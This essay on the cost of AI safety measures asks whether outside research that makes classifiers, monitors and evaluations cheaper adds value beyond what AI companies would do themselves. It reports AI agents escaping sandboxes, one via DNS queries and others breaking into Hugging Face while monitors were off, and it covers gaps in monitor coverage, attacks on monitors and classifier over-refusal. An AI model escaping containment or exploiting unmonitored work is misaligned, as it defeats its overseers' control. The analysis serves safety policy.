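# Cheaper AI Safety Measures: What Outside Researchers Add When AI Companies Already Want to Cut the Cost

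## What AI safety measures cost and why some people want them cheaper

AI safety measures are the steps developers take to keep an AI system from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or because the system acts against its developers' intentions. These measures require computing power, labour and time. The companies that build the most capable systems would like to spend less on them, and outside researchers also look for ways to reduce the cost. If the companies would find the same savings anyway, the outside work may add very little. Whether they would depends a good deal on the measure.

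People in the field call these builders frontier AI companies. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column in Mint, names four, which are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Their models answer questions and also work as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer by running code, browsing and using other software. An outside researcher is anyone who works on AI safety but is not employed by a frontier company, such as an academic or someone at a nonprofit or specialised startup. Some outside researchers still spend time inside the companies. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that on November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to assess its models with access to some internal resources.

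### The main kinds of measure

Safety measures that run while a model is in use are usually called safeguards. The most familiar is the misuse classifier, a second model that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful. Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples generated from a written list of permitted and restricted topics, a method that Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Such a classifier should let through a question about high-school chemistry and block one about purifying a restricted chemical. It also reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway.

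Monitoring is automated review of what an agent does and writes, used to detect misbehaviour by the AI itself. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet from an environment that should have had no connection. It used DNS queries, the lookups that turn web names into addresses. Monitors caught it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, according to Diario TI's report on OpenAI's monitoring (2026).

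Monitoring is a control measure, a precaution meant to prevent serious harm even if a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A simpler control measure is the sandbox, a sealed environment for running a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training clusters that the company has completely cut off from the internet.

Other measures are investigations. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran such tests on a forthcoming model, Astra, in August 2026, concluded that it could not rule out "critical" skill at cyberattacks, and then expanded its safety testing. An alignment audit examines one model for hidden goals or other unwanted tendencies. Apollo Research is to do this kind of work at OpenAI,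 checking, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers and whether models have tried to do so during internal use. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Goodfire's researchers are to do this at OpenAI, partly to help monitor and debug training runs.

### The alignment tax

Each of these measures makes a system more expensive or less useful than it would otherwise be. This difference is called the alignment tax, or safety tax. The entry *Alignment tax* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines it as the additional cost of making an AI aligned, relative to an unaligned one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* warns against taking "tax" to mean only money, since writers on AI safety also use the term for developer time, extra computing and lost performance. The term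 can be used just as broadly when comparing any safer system with a less safe one.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a 2020 talk called *Current work in AI alignment*, distinguished two responses to the alignment tax. One is to persuade individual developers to bear it, or help groups of them coordinate so that they all do. The other is to reduce it, either by speeding up work on algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a 2026 essay from a group that studies control measures, makes nearly the same distinction. A developer has a safety budget, the amount of usefulness it will give up for safety. Advocates can try to enlarge the budget, or researchers can improve the technology so that the same sacrifice yields more safety. Work on cheaper safeguards is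 a way to reduce the tax.

### What the tax consists of

Computing is the easiest expense to measure. Sharma and colleagues found that running their classifiers added about 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring system for agents uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it watches, though the figure varies a good deal with the kind of work. The two percentages can't be used to rank classifiers against monitors because the systems do different jobs. Monitoring agents also involves expenses beyond computing. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) points to the storage of every model call, reasoning step and tool use, and to the people who must review whatever the automatic systems flag.

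A classifier also makes mistakes, many of which affect its users. The system that Sharma and colleagues tested on Anthropic's real traffic raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. On a million requests that is 3,800 extra refusals, most of them presumably of harmless questions. A company can lower this number by making the classifier less strict, but then more attacks get through. An early prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to break it, but its refusal rate was far higher than that of the later versions. Any claim that a classifier has become cheaper should therefore also report how many requests it refuses and how many attacks it misses.

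Those hours of attack also take skilled labour. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to defeat the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a success. Audits use fewer people but more of each person's time. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, a total of two years of specialist work. Such specialists are scarce. In an estimate published by Mint, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai could identify 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at the four companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figure was too low, but none gave a better one.

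Delay is harder to price and may well be the largest cost. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped one form of training on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened security and extended its monitoring. On August 18, its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Part of the cost comes from competition. Rodriguez (2026) observes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that a rival can use every week a company holds back to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers.

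Safety measures can also reduce performance. A safer system may do its work less well or be unable to do some of it. During the same episode, OpenAI suspended the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any task that let them run code or use tools with internet access. The models were as capable as before, but the company could temporarily do less with them.

These costs come in different units. Redwood Research suggests putting them on a common scale by comparing how fast the developer moves towards its goals with how fast it would move if it ignored the danger from its own AI. On this scale, a measure might be equivalent to a 20% slowdown in everything the company does. That figure has to be estimated, but it makes it possible to compare a computing bill with a month's wait.

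### Costs per request and costs per model

A company pays some of these costs with every request and others once for each model. The computing cost of a classifier or monitor roughly doubles when traffic doubles, while a capability evaluation costs the same however many people later use the model. In November 2024, Tech Policy Press' *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* estimated that a good set of tests before release would cost about $235,000, or 0.12% of the $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini model. The estimate is rough, as the article notes, and doesn't include the value of the time a model spends waiting for the tests.

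Costs that arise once per model recur with each new model, and developers have to keep rebuilding their tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that newer models get better at noticing when a situation is artificial, so a test that looked realistic to one generation may be transparent to the next. Many safeguards have both per-model and running costs. Developers must train a classifier and try to break it before it handles any traffic, and it then adds overhead for as long as it runs.

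For the recurring part, the percentage that companies quote is only half of what one needs to know. The other half is coverage, the share of a model's activity to which the company applies the safeguard:

bill = overhead × coverage × computing used by the models

Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing a month to run its models, and a monitor with an overhead of 20% watches a quarter of their activity. The monitor uses 0.20 × 0.25 × 100 = 5 units. Extending it to all activity would raise that to 20 units. To watch everything with the original 5 units, someone would have to cut the overhead to 5%.

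A company can spend less on monitoring by making the monitor cheaper or by monitoring less of the AI's work. The savings look the same in the accounts, but a monitor has no chance of catching problems in work it doesn't cover. In July 2026, agents running on an internal OpenAI model escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Diario TI reports that the escape began during cybersecurity evaluations for which OpenAI did not have its misalignment monitors switched on.

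### Why cheapness is thought to matter

If a developer will give up only so much usefulness for safety, it will tend to choose the measures that add the most safety for the least loss of usefulness, and it may never adopt an expensive one. Redwood Research considers it reasonably likely that an important part of the reduction in risk will come from a few safety-minded people inside the companies who put cheap techniques into practice. Anthropic's classifiers show how much cost can matter. In 2025 Sharma and colleagues presented their overhead and refusal rate as compatible with practical use, but a year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the same two factors had limited the system's viability. Lawmakers also find a cheap measure easier to require, and *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues more generally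 that falling compliance costs ease the tradeoff between regulating too early and regulating too late. However, Redwood Research adds that when a company acts to satisfy a regulator or the public, it may matter more that outsiders can understand and verify a measure than that the measure is cheap.

### The redundancy argument

None of this yet gives outside researchers a reason to work on the problem. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) noted that alignment work has commercial as well as safety value, and advised governments and other public-interest institutions to support specifically the alignment work that reduces risks from accidents or misuse. The closest published statement of the sceptical view is a 2026 forum post, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*. It argues that commercial incentives largely determine how much a company spends on safety, so a donor who funds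 work similar to the company's own mostly replaces spending that would have happened anyway. Its strongest doubts are about projects that an AI company might have produced itself a couple of months later.

Applied to the cost of safeguards, the argument needs four premises:

1. The company itself pays for the safeguard. The computing bill and the lost customers are its own, so it gains from any saving.
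2. It responds by making the safeguard cheaper and does not weaken or drop it. Less coverage or a laxer classifier would also save money, but neither would do the job of the research.
3. It can do so about as soon without outside help. Its own staff have the ideas, the data and the access to models that the work requires.
4. The saving reaches everyone who needs it. That includes other developers, who may have less money and fewer specialists, and any regulator who might want to make the measure compulsory.

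If all four hold, outside work on lowering the cost of that safeguard has little counterfactual value, because much the same thing would have happened without it. This conclusion can be right for one measure and wrong for another. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* itself exempts research that companies have little commercial reason to do, such as more ambitious approaches to alignment and methods for verifying treaties.

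The post also makes an argument that does not rely on these premises. Visible accidents alarm companies, governments and the public, which leads to more spending on safety and possibly to regulation. Outside work that prevents small accidents may therefore remove some of the pressure for other precautions. On this view, even a saving that no company would have found itself could do little good in the long run. The post limits this argument to the period before AI systems are able to take over the world, and says good control measures become very important after that.

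## How to measure what an outside contribution adds

The counterfactual value of a piece of work is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose an outside researcher publishes a method that halves the cost of a monitor, and a company adopts it. The method may be excellent and still have almost no counterfactual value if the company was about to finish its own equivalent.

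80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, uses a car crash to illustrate the idea in an early post, *Just what is making a difference*. A person whose mother is injured in the crash pushes the paramedics aside and gives her first aid. She survives with permanent spinal damage. The paramedics would have saved her without that damage, so the first aid saved her life but left her worse off than if the paramedics had treated her.

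With cheaper safeguards, the answer depends on whether the company would have found the saving itself, and when. If nobody else would have done the work, the outside researcher can take credit for the whole benefit for as long as the method stays in use. If the company would have got there later, the researcher can take credit only for the time in between. For a benefit that is steady from month to month:

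counterfactual value = monthly benefit × months gained

Sometimes outside work only displaces someone else's, and the number of months gained is zero. A company might hear that an academic group is working on a cheaper classifier, drop its own project, and receive the same classifier on the date it would have finished its own. The academic group's contribution is then whatever the company's engineers do with the time they saved.

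Usually nobody outside the company knows which of these cases applies, so an estimate has to average over them. Suppose a method will stay useful for three years, and there is a 70% chance that the company would have found it six months later and a 30% chance that it would never have found it. The expected gain is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 36 = 15 months, and more than two thirds of that comes from the less likely case. The work can therefore add a lot even if the company would probably have done it anyway.

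### Replaceability

Writers in the effective altruism movement first worked through this problem for jobs. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagined a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. Such jobs are competitive, so if she turned hers down, the charity would hire someone else, who might save nine. Her decision to take the job would therefore save only one extra life a week. The early 80,000 Hours post made a stronger claim, that most people would make almost no difference in a competitive "ethical" career.

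80,000 Hours later retreated from this position. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Benjamin Todd apologised for having sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view, which may have put people off useful jobs. An employer may fail to find anyone else at the same salary and leave the post empty, or the best candidate may be much better than the runner-up. The runner-up also goes on to do something else, which may be just as valuable. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, had already pointed out that filling one job sets off a chain of replacements, so it isn't enough to compare oneself with the next person in line. Even if allowing for replacement halves a large benefit, what remains can still be large.

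Simple labour economics gives a way to estimate the discount. In the model that 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses, a new entrant to a job market pushes the wage down slightly. Employers respond by hiring a few more people, and some other workers leave for better pay elsewhere. If a small fall in the wage leads employers to add *d* jobs and other workers to withdraw from *s* jobs, one new entrant adds

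*d* / (*d* + *s*)

jobs on average. When the two responses are equally strong, the answer is half a job. When a licensing body fixes the number of posts, *d* is zero and the entrant adds nothing. When an employer hires everyone who meets a demanding standard, *d* is very large and the entrant adds nearly a whole job. The post puts GiveWell, which evaluates charities, in this last group.

Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, said the same of the trading firm Jane Street, and added that hiring decisions are so opaque that the counterfactual is nearly impossible to estimate cleanly. Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments, arguing that a firm's hiring standard can rise as more good people enter the field, and that being unsure of the details is no reason to assume that each person adds a full job. Todd, also in the comments, suggested a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary job markets.

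The sceptic's case is stronger for research results than for jobs, because a second discovery of the same method adds very little, whereas a second doctor treats more patients. Someone who trains as an interpretability researcher may well add nearly a whole researcher to a field that is short of them, but then spend two years on a technique that a company is already testing. Objections to the replaceability argument in hiring therefore don't show that a duplicate project adds much.

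### A worked example

Suppose a safeguard costs a company $100 million a year, and the company's own engineers would halve that cost in twelve months. An outside team does it in six. For the next six months, the company pays at a rate of $50 million a year instead of $100 million, so it saves $25 million. After the twelfth month, it pays what it would have paid anyway.

If the safeguard already covered all of the model's activity, it catches only what it would have caught before. The outside team has made the company $25 million richer without improving safety.

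Now suppose $100 million a year was the most the company would spend, and that it paid for only 40% coverage. Full coverage would have cost $250 million. When the price halves, the company saves no money this time, but the same budget buys 80% coverage six months early.

| Months 7 to 12 | Company's spending | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full coverage, no outside team | $50 million | 100% |
| Full coverage, outside team | $25 million | 100% |
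| Fixed budget, no outside team | $50 million | 40% |
| Fixed budget, outside team | $50 million | 80% |

The value of the extra coverage depends on what the model does in the work that would otherwise go uncovered. If the model seriously misbehaved ten times a month, evenly across its work, and the safeguard caught 90% of the cases it covered, the extra 40 percentage points of coverage would catch about 22 more incidents over the six months (10 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 6). The real number would probably be lower, because a company that can afford to cover only 40% of the work will presumably start with the riskiest part.

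Both results depend heavily on how long the company would have taken on its own. If its engineers would have needed seven months instead of twelve, the outside team gains one month, worth about $4 million or one month of the wider coverage. If they would have needed eighteen, the gain doubles to a year.

They depend just as much on the assumption about the budget. Redwood Research describes a situation where a fixed budget is realistic. Employees who worry about the risks, and whom the company wants to keep, bargain with it for changes up to some total cost. Because the employees choose the changes, they will pick those that add the most safety for their cost, and a cheaper safeguard leaves room for more. A company that acts mainly to satisfy a regulator or the public has no such general safety budget. If a law required it to monitor everything, it would presumably do so at either price and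 keep any savings from a cheaper method.

The $25 million might still do some good in the full-coverage case. Redwood Research also considers a developer that takes the risks seriously but has a competitor close behind. If moving faster brings this developer diminishing returns, anything that makes it more productive will lead it to spend somewhat more on safety. Redwood Research expects this effect to be weaker than it first appears, because advances at one company spread to its rivals.

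### The company's response to outside work

One guess about how a company behaves is that its safety budget is fixed. The 2026 forum post behind the redundancy argument uses a different model, in which a company pays for safety because safety protects its brand and prevents harm that would lead to lawsuits or regulation. The company keeps paying until another dollar spent on safety brings the same commercial benefit as another dollar spent on making its models more capable.

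Suppose outsiders then do some of the safety work that the company finds commercially useful. The company's next dollar on safety is worth less to it than its next dollar on capabilities, so it moves money from safety to capabilities until the two are equal again. Total safety effort ends up about where it started. The author thinks such work has roughly zero impact, plus a small harm because the company will mostly use the money it saves to race faster. If the outsiders publish, they save money for every company that uses the work. The author does not think this harm matters much while safety budgets are so small.

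The author exempts research with little commercial use, and also makes some allowance for people who do commercially useful work. Those who care about catastrophic risk may do this work better than the market demands, and may be less willing to accept a superficial fix that leaves a model deceptive. Some companies may also spend money on preventing catastrophe for its own sake. If a company puts humanity's interests first and has the judgement to act on that, saving it money is good. Timing matters too, because the author thinks commercial incentives were quite low until the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

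The author accepts that none of this needs a theory of equilibrium, because a careful counterfactual already includes the company's reaction, but thinks people usually consider counterfactuals too narrowly. A team that asks only whether anyone else is working on its method will overlook the money the company moves elsewhere once the method is available.

A more serious difficulty is that the model describes outsiders who do part of the company's safety work for it, while work on cheaper safeguards changes what the company gets for its next dollar. In the worked example, a dollar buys twice as much coverage after the price halves. A company that had stopped at 40% because more coverage wasn't worth the money should now find that some of it is. It will stay at 40% only if further coverage has almost no commercial value.

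Coverage could rise to less than 80% under the model. If the commercial value of extra coverage falls off quickly, the company might go from 40% to 50% and cut its spending from $100 million a year to $62.5 million. But the model gives no general reason to expect coverage not to rise at all. For a company without full coverage, the claim that outside work on cost is redundant must therefore depend mainly on the company halving the price itself at about the same time.

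### Evidence from publicly funded research

Economists have studied a similar question for decades. Governments fund a lot of research and development (R&D), and some of that money may go to projects that firms would otherwise have financed themselves. Economists call this crowding out, and they use the term crowding in when public research leads firms to spend more of their own money.

*Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) reviewed 35 years of statistical studies. Of 33 sets of results, 11 suggested that public money replaced private money on balance. This result appeared in 9 of the 19 studies of individual firms or parts of firms, but in only 2 of the 14 studies of whole industries or economies.

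The reviewers warned against treating these counts as conclusive. The studies covered different countries, periods and kinds of funding, and none was a designed experiment. Industry-wide studies may also overstate the effect of public money. When a field becomes promising, governments and firms both put money into it, so their spending rises together even if neither causes the other. Public money can also push up researchers' pay, as Austan Goolsbee found for American scientists and engineers in a 1998 study that the review discusses. Firms may then spend more on research without getting more of it.

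The review also explains when to expect crowding out. A firm ranks its projects by expected return and funds them in order until the next one would not cover the cost of capital. If a government pays for a project above that cutoff, the firm saves its own money on research it would have done anyway, so only projects below the cutoff add new research. Officials who need visible successes are tempted to choose projects above it. An outside researcher who wants a method adopted quickly faces much the same temptation, since a company with a $100 million bill would presumably rank a project to halve it near the top.

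Public research can also change how much R&D a firm funds by making its other projects more promising. David and colleagues report a study of the American drug industry in which Andrew Toole matched public and private spending across seven classes of medical technology over fifteen years. A 1% increase in the stock of public basic research was associated with a rise of about 0.5% in private R&D six to eight years later.

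Later economists looked for changes in public funding that were unrelated to how promising a field was. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) used defence research, where military priorities drive much of the spending, so predicted changes in it can serve as something like a natural experiment. They found that public R&D funding increased private R&D funding, both in industries across OECD countries and in individual French firms. In the working-paper version, Moretti and colleagues (2019) estimated that a 10% increase in government-funded R&D raised privately funded R&D by 5% to 6%.

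Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, studied grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Quirks in the agency's peer-review rules gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their prospects. An additional $10 million in grants led to a net increase of 2.3 private-sector patents. Because the increase is net, it suggests that firms did not simply drop equivalent work of their own.

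These studies make it hard to argue that outside research generally displaces companies' own work, but they are weaker evidence about safeguards in particular. According to the NBER's summary of *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, private firms usually leave basic research alone because its ideas are hard to take directly to market. A cheaper classifier, by contrast, saves a company money from the day it is installed. The medical findings therefore apply much better to an outsider who brings an idea companies weren't pursuing than to one who tunes a system they already run. The timescales also differ greatly, with a lag of six to eight years in the drug industry and a gain of six months in the worked example.

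The economists also measured private spending and patents, neither of which measures safety. An AI company that responded to outside research by spending more on R&D would count as crowding in even if it spent all the extra money on capabilities.

Goolsbee's finding about pay probably applies here better than the rest, because AI safety specialists are scarce. An outside team may have to recruit people who would otherwise have worked on the same problem inside a company. Suppose the team in the worked example hired two of the company's engineers, and the company's own project would then have taken fifteen months. The team would appear to have saved nine months, but it would actually have saved six, because without the team those engineers would have stayed and the company would have finished in twelve.

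## When a company has reason to make a safety measure cheaper

How soon a company would cut the cost of a safeguard on its own depends partly on how much it would gain. In 1932 the economist John Hicks proposed that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation and have studied it extensively in energy. In a 2002 study of American patents from 1970 to 1994, David Popp found that higher energy prices led to more patents on energy-saving technology. An AI company whose monitors use a fifth as much computing as its models has a similar reason to look for cheaper monitors.

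Unlike a steelmaker, which can't make steel without energy, an AI company can run a model without a monitor. It can save money immediately by switching the safeguard off, applying it to less of the model's work, or replacing it with a worse one. Cost pressure leads to a cheaper safeguard of equal quality only if these alternatives would cost the company more than they save.

### Four conditions

Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year, and $10 million of research would halve that. The company would then pay $60 million in the first year, including the research. It will drop the safeguard instead unless it expects doing so to cost more than $60 million in lost customers, fines or lawsuits.

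Suppose the company could also buy a poorer safeguard for $20 million, and that getting caught would cost it $200 million. If the chance of getting caught is 20%, the poorer safeguard has an expected cost of $20 million + 0.2 × $200 million = $60 million, the same as doing the research. If the chance is lower, the company can expect to save money by choosing the poorer safeguard.

The company therefore has good reason to do the research when four conditions hold:

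1. It pays for the measure itself.
2. The bill grows with use.
3. Something obliges it to keep the measure.
4. Someone would notice a loss of quality.

These conditions spell out when the first two premises of the redundancy argument are likely to be true.

A developer has less reason to make safety measures cheaper if it leaves them to its customers. The French company Mistral publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others can run and modify them. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral says its business customers can build whatever safety controls they need. Mistral saves nothing when those controls get cheaper, and many of its customers presumably spend too little on them to justify their own research into cutting the cost.

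Companies that keep their weights private can also leave safety measures to others. Many businesses build products on a model through an API, an interface that lets their software call the model directly. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, point out that these products may lack much of the protection in the model developer's own app, and that safety then becomes the business's responsibility. They found little or no published research on how widely or how well such businesses apply safeguards, and some businesses probably apply none.

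The second condition matters because the research has to save more than it costs. Halving a $100 million annual bill saves $50 million a year, and the saving grows with traffic. A set of tests before release might cost $235,000, so halving that would save less than $120,000 per model, which wouldn't pay for many months of a specialist's time. The company will probably just pay for the tests or run fewer of them.

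A one-off cost can still matter if it includes delay. In November 2026, Anthropic pushed back the start of training for its next model by six weeks, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the "costly delays". If a test held up a model for six weeks, the company would have a strong reason to make the test faster and an equally strong reason to end it early.

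Car airbags show the effect of the third condition. According to the newsletter Platypus Economics, they cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save around 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life. The US government values a life saved at around $10 million when it assesses policies, so airbags are well worth the money. But the people in the car get that benefit, and the carmaker might still prefer to leave airbags out. Since federal law requires them in every new car, a carmaker that wants to spend less has to find a cheaper airbag.

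AI companies have found it easier to escape promises they made voluntarily. Seven outside reviewers graded companies for the July 2026 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk. Axios reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems reached certain danger thresholds. A pause is expensive, and engineers can't do much to make one cheaper. No law held the companies to these promises, so they could avoid the expense by changing them.

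An obligation can also be too loose. If a law requires a company to monitor its agents but doesn't specify how much of their work to check, the company can comply and still reduce coverage. Lower coverage isn't always bad. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) suggests that developers might get most of the safety benefit by reserving expensive, specialised agents for the less than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. Similarly, a safeguard with an overhead of 500% would add only 5% to the computing bill if it covered 1% of activity. A rival that skipped it would gain little, which weakens the usual objection that competition drives out costly safety measures. But it is hard to know in advance which 1% to cover.

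The fourth condition is perhaps the hardest to meet, because a classifier's mistaken refusals are easier to notice than the attacks it misses. Customers complain when it refuses a harmless question, but an attacker who gets past it has reason to keep quiet. A company that makes its classifier less strict will hear fewer complaints, and may not learn for months that it is missing more attacks. Outsiders are in an even worse position because, as Strauss and colleagues note, only the companies have the usage logs, incident reports and internal test results that would reveal the change. Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars produced much lower emissions in official tests than on the road.

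Evaluators working inside the companies might catch this. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to employees', with offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But the evaluators would have to test the same safeguard repeatedly to notice a gradual decline, and they would need to be free to report what they found.

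### How much safety a given sacrifice buys

The company also has to choose among safety measures. In Redwood Research's safety-usefulness tradeoff model, it spends its safety budget first on whatever adds the most safety per unit of usefulness lost. Suppose a monitor prevents ten serious incidents a year for every 1% it slows the company down, and a sandbox prevents six. The company will choose the monitor first. If researchers then halve the slowdown from the sandbox, it will prevent twelve incidents for every 1%, and the company should choose the sandbox first.

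So researchers can change which measures a company adopts, as well as how much it pays for them. With a larger budget, the company would adopt measures further down the list. The most expensive ones could include not training or deploying a model whose risks it can't reduce.

The model fits best when the developer is reasonable but in a hurry. Such a developer shares the beliefs and values of the people pressing for safety, but deploys its AI anyway because, for example, it thinks letting a competitor a year behind catch up would be disastrous. The model can also fit a developer that cares less about the risks but bargains with worried employees.

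The essay's author thinks it fails in cases that may well be more important, when a company acts to satisfy a third party with other beliefs or priorities:

- A company under pressure from staff who haven't thought much about the risks will choose whatever pleases them at the least cost.
- Outside risk assessors have to justify their conclusions to some audience, so they concentrate on what they can justify, and the company does too.
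- Lawmakers have to pick measures in advance, favour those that outsiders can verify, and contend with lobbying by the companies.

A legal limit on the total risk of an AI takeover would in theory solve this, because the company would look for the cheapest way to stay under it. The author doesn't expect such a limit to work. He estimates that companies will run a takeover risk of perhaps 10% or 20% a year, which regulators would find insane if they believed it. An official assessment that put the risk below an acceptable limit would therefore almost certainly be wrong.

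The author favours control measures partly because third parties have influence, and outsiders can test these measures more reliably than they can test whether a model is aligned. A reader of the essay objected that monitors can be attacked, so better hacking by AI could undo many of the gains from cheap control techniques.

The author has also become less hopeful about cheap techniques and keener on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. Anthropic's November 2026 delay of its next model is one such sacrifice. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Share prices move for many reasons,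 but investors don't seem to have punished the company for the delay.

A larger safety budget can reduce the value of outside work in two ways. The company can afford more coverage at the old price, so a cheaper method adds less than it would have before. And with another hundred people working on safety, the company will probably find some of the savings itself sooner.

### Benefits that go to other people

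Even a company that would gain from some research may do too little of it, because it pays the full cost while much of the benefit may go to others who learn from the results. Richard Nelson explained this problem in 1959, as did Kenneth Arrow in 1962. For example, a project that costs $30 million might save five companies $20 million each. The total savings would be $100 million, but any company that paid for the project alone would lose $10 million.

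In principle the company could sell the results to the other four. But Arrow pointed out that a buyer can't tell what information is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay. Nelson argued that this problem is worst in basic research, because nobody can predict where the results will be useful. A company that makes many different products has a better chance of using the results itself.

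This problem is fairly mild for classifiers and monitors at the largest companies. A company that spends $10 million to save $50 million a year comes out ahead even if every rival copies the method. At a smaller company with a $5 million bill, the same project would take four years to pay for itself, so the company will probably wait for someone else to do it.

The problem is much more serious when the benefit is a lower chance of catastrophe. Platypus Economics, using a framework by the growth economist Chad Jones, considers a case where advanced AI carries a 1% risk of existential catastrophe each year, or about a one-in-three chance over 40 years. Most of the people who would die have no stake in any AI company, and a company's shareholders can lose no more as investors than their shares are worth. A company that weighed only its own losses would therefore spend far too little on preventing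 such a catastrophe. The newsletter concludes that society should spend a lot more on AI safety than it does now. It also notes that Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic.

### Safety work that pays for itself

Some safety research makes money for the company that does it. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique, but that it also makes models much more helpful.

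Some writers call such work an alignment windfall, in contrast to the alignment tax. One definition of a windfall is an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful future AI and also to increase the company's profits within 3 to 12 months. If researchers found more windfalls, companies would adopt safer methods without anyone having to persuade or compel them.

Outsiders can help even when a company would profit from making a safety measure cheaper, because the company can only pursue opportunities it knows about. Start-ups in particular tend to plan a few months ahead and to keep their discoveries secret. An academic has more freedom to try an idea with no obvious use and will usually publish the result. An outsider who discovers a profitable idea can therefore lead many companies to adopt it sooner, although they will need little help to develop it once it is known.

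Companies are also likely to develop only the profitable part of an idea. Delaney and colleagues expected them to concentrate on forms of human feedback that were nearly ready to use, such as RLHF, and to be less interested in debate, a speculative method in which two AI systems criticise each other's reasoning before a human judge. Debate is meant for tasks too hard for people to check unaided, so it may matter more for safety later, but it still needed years of research.

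In some areas, safety and profit conflict. An agent that manages a supply chain has to plan ahead and pursue its goals persistently. Much the same tendencies concern researchers who worry about AI systems seeking power, but curbing those tendencies could make the agent less valuable.

### What companies chose to research

Delaney and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of safety research AI companies would neglect. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to one research approach. They then judged whether each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation or make its products more useful, and used these judgments to predict where research would grow.

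| Approach | Share of papers | Main incentive for companies | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback | 39% | More helpful models | Stays large |
| Interpretability | 24% | Hiring, better understanding of models | Stays large |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 13% | Use in higher-stakes work | Stays large |
| Safety evaluations | 11% | Satisfying regulators | Stays large |
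| Power-seeking | 4% | Weak, may limit usefulness | Some growth |
| Honest AI | 4% | More reliable products | Some growth |
| Safety by design (alternatives to current methods) | 3% | Weak | Neglected |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 3% | Privacy law, evidence of safety | Some growth |
| Model organisms (building misaligned models to study) | 1% | Weak, may invite regulation | Neglected |
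| Multi-agent safety | 0% | Agents that work well together | Neglected |
| Control | 0% | Use of models that may be misaligned | Some growth |

The four largest approaches account for 69 of the 80 papers. These shares are only a rough guide to the companies' work, because companies keep some research secret. This is especially likely for robustness, where publishing a defence can help attackers. The search also missed some relevant papers, including work by DeepMind on cooperation between AI systems. The forecasts deliberately leave out the values of the companies' staff, though those values may lead the companies to do research that commercial incentives alone would not support.

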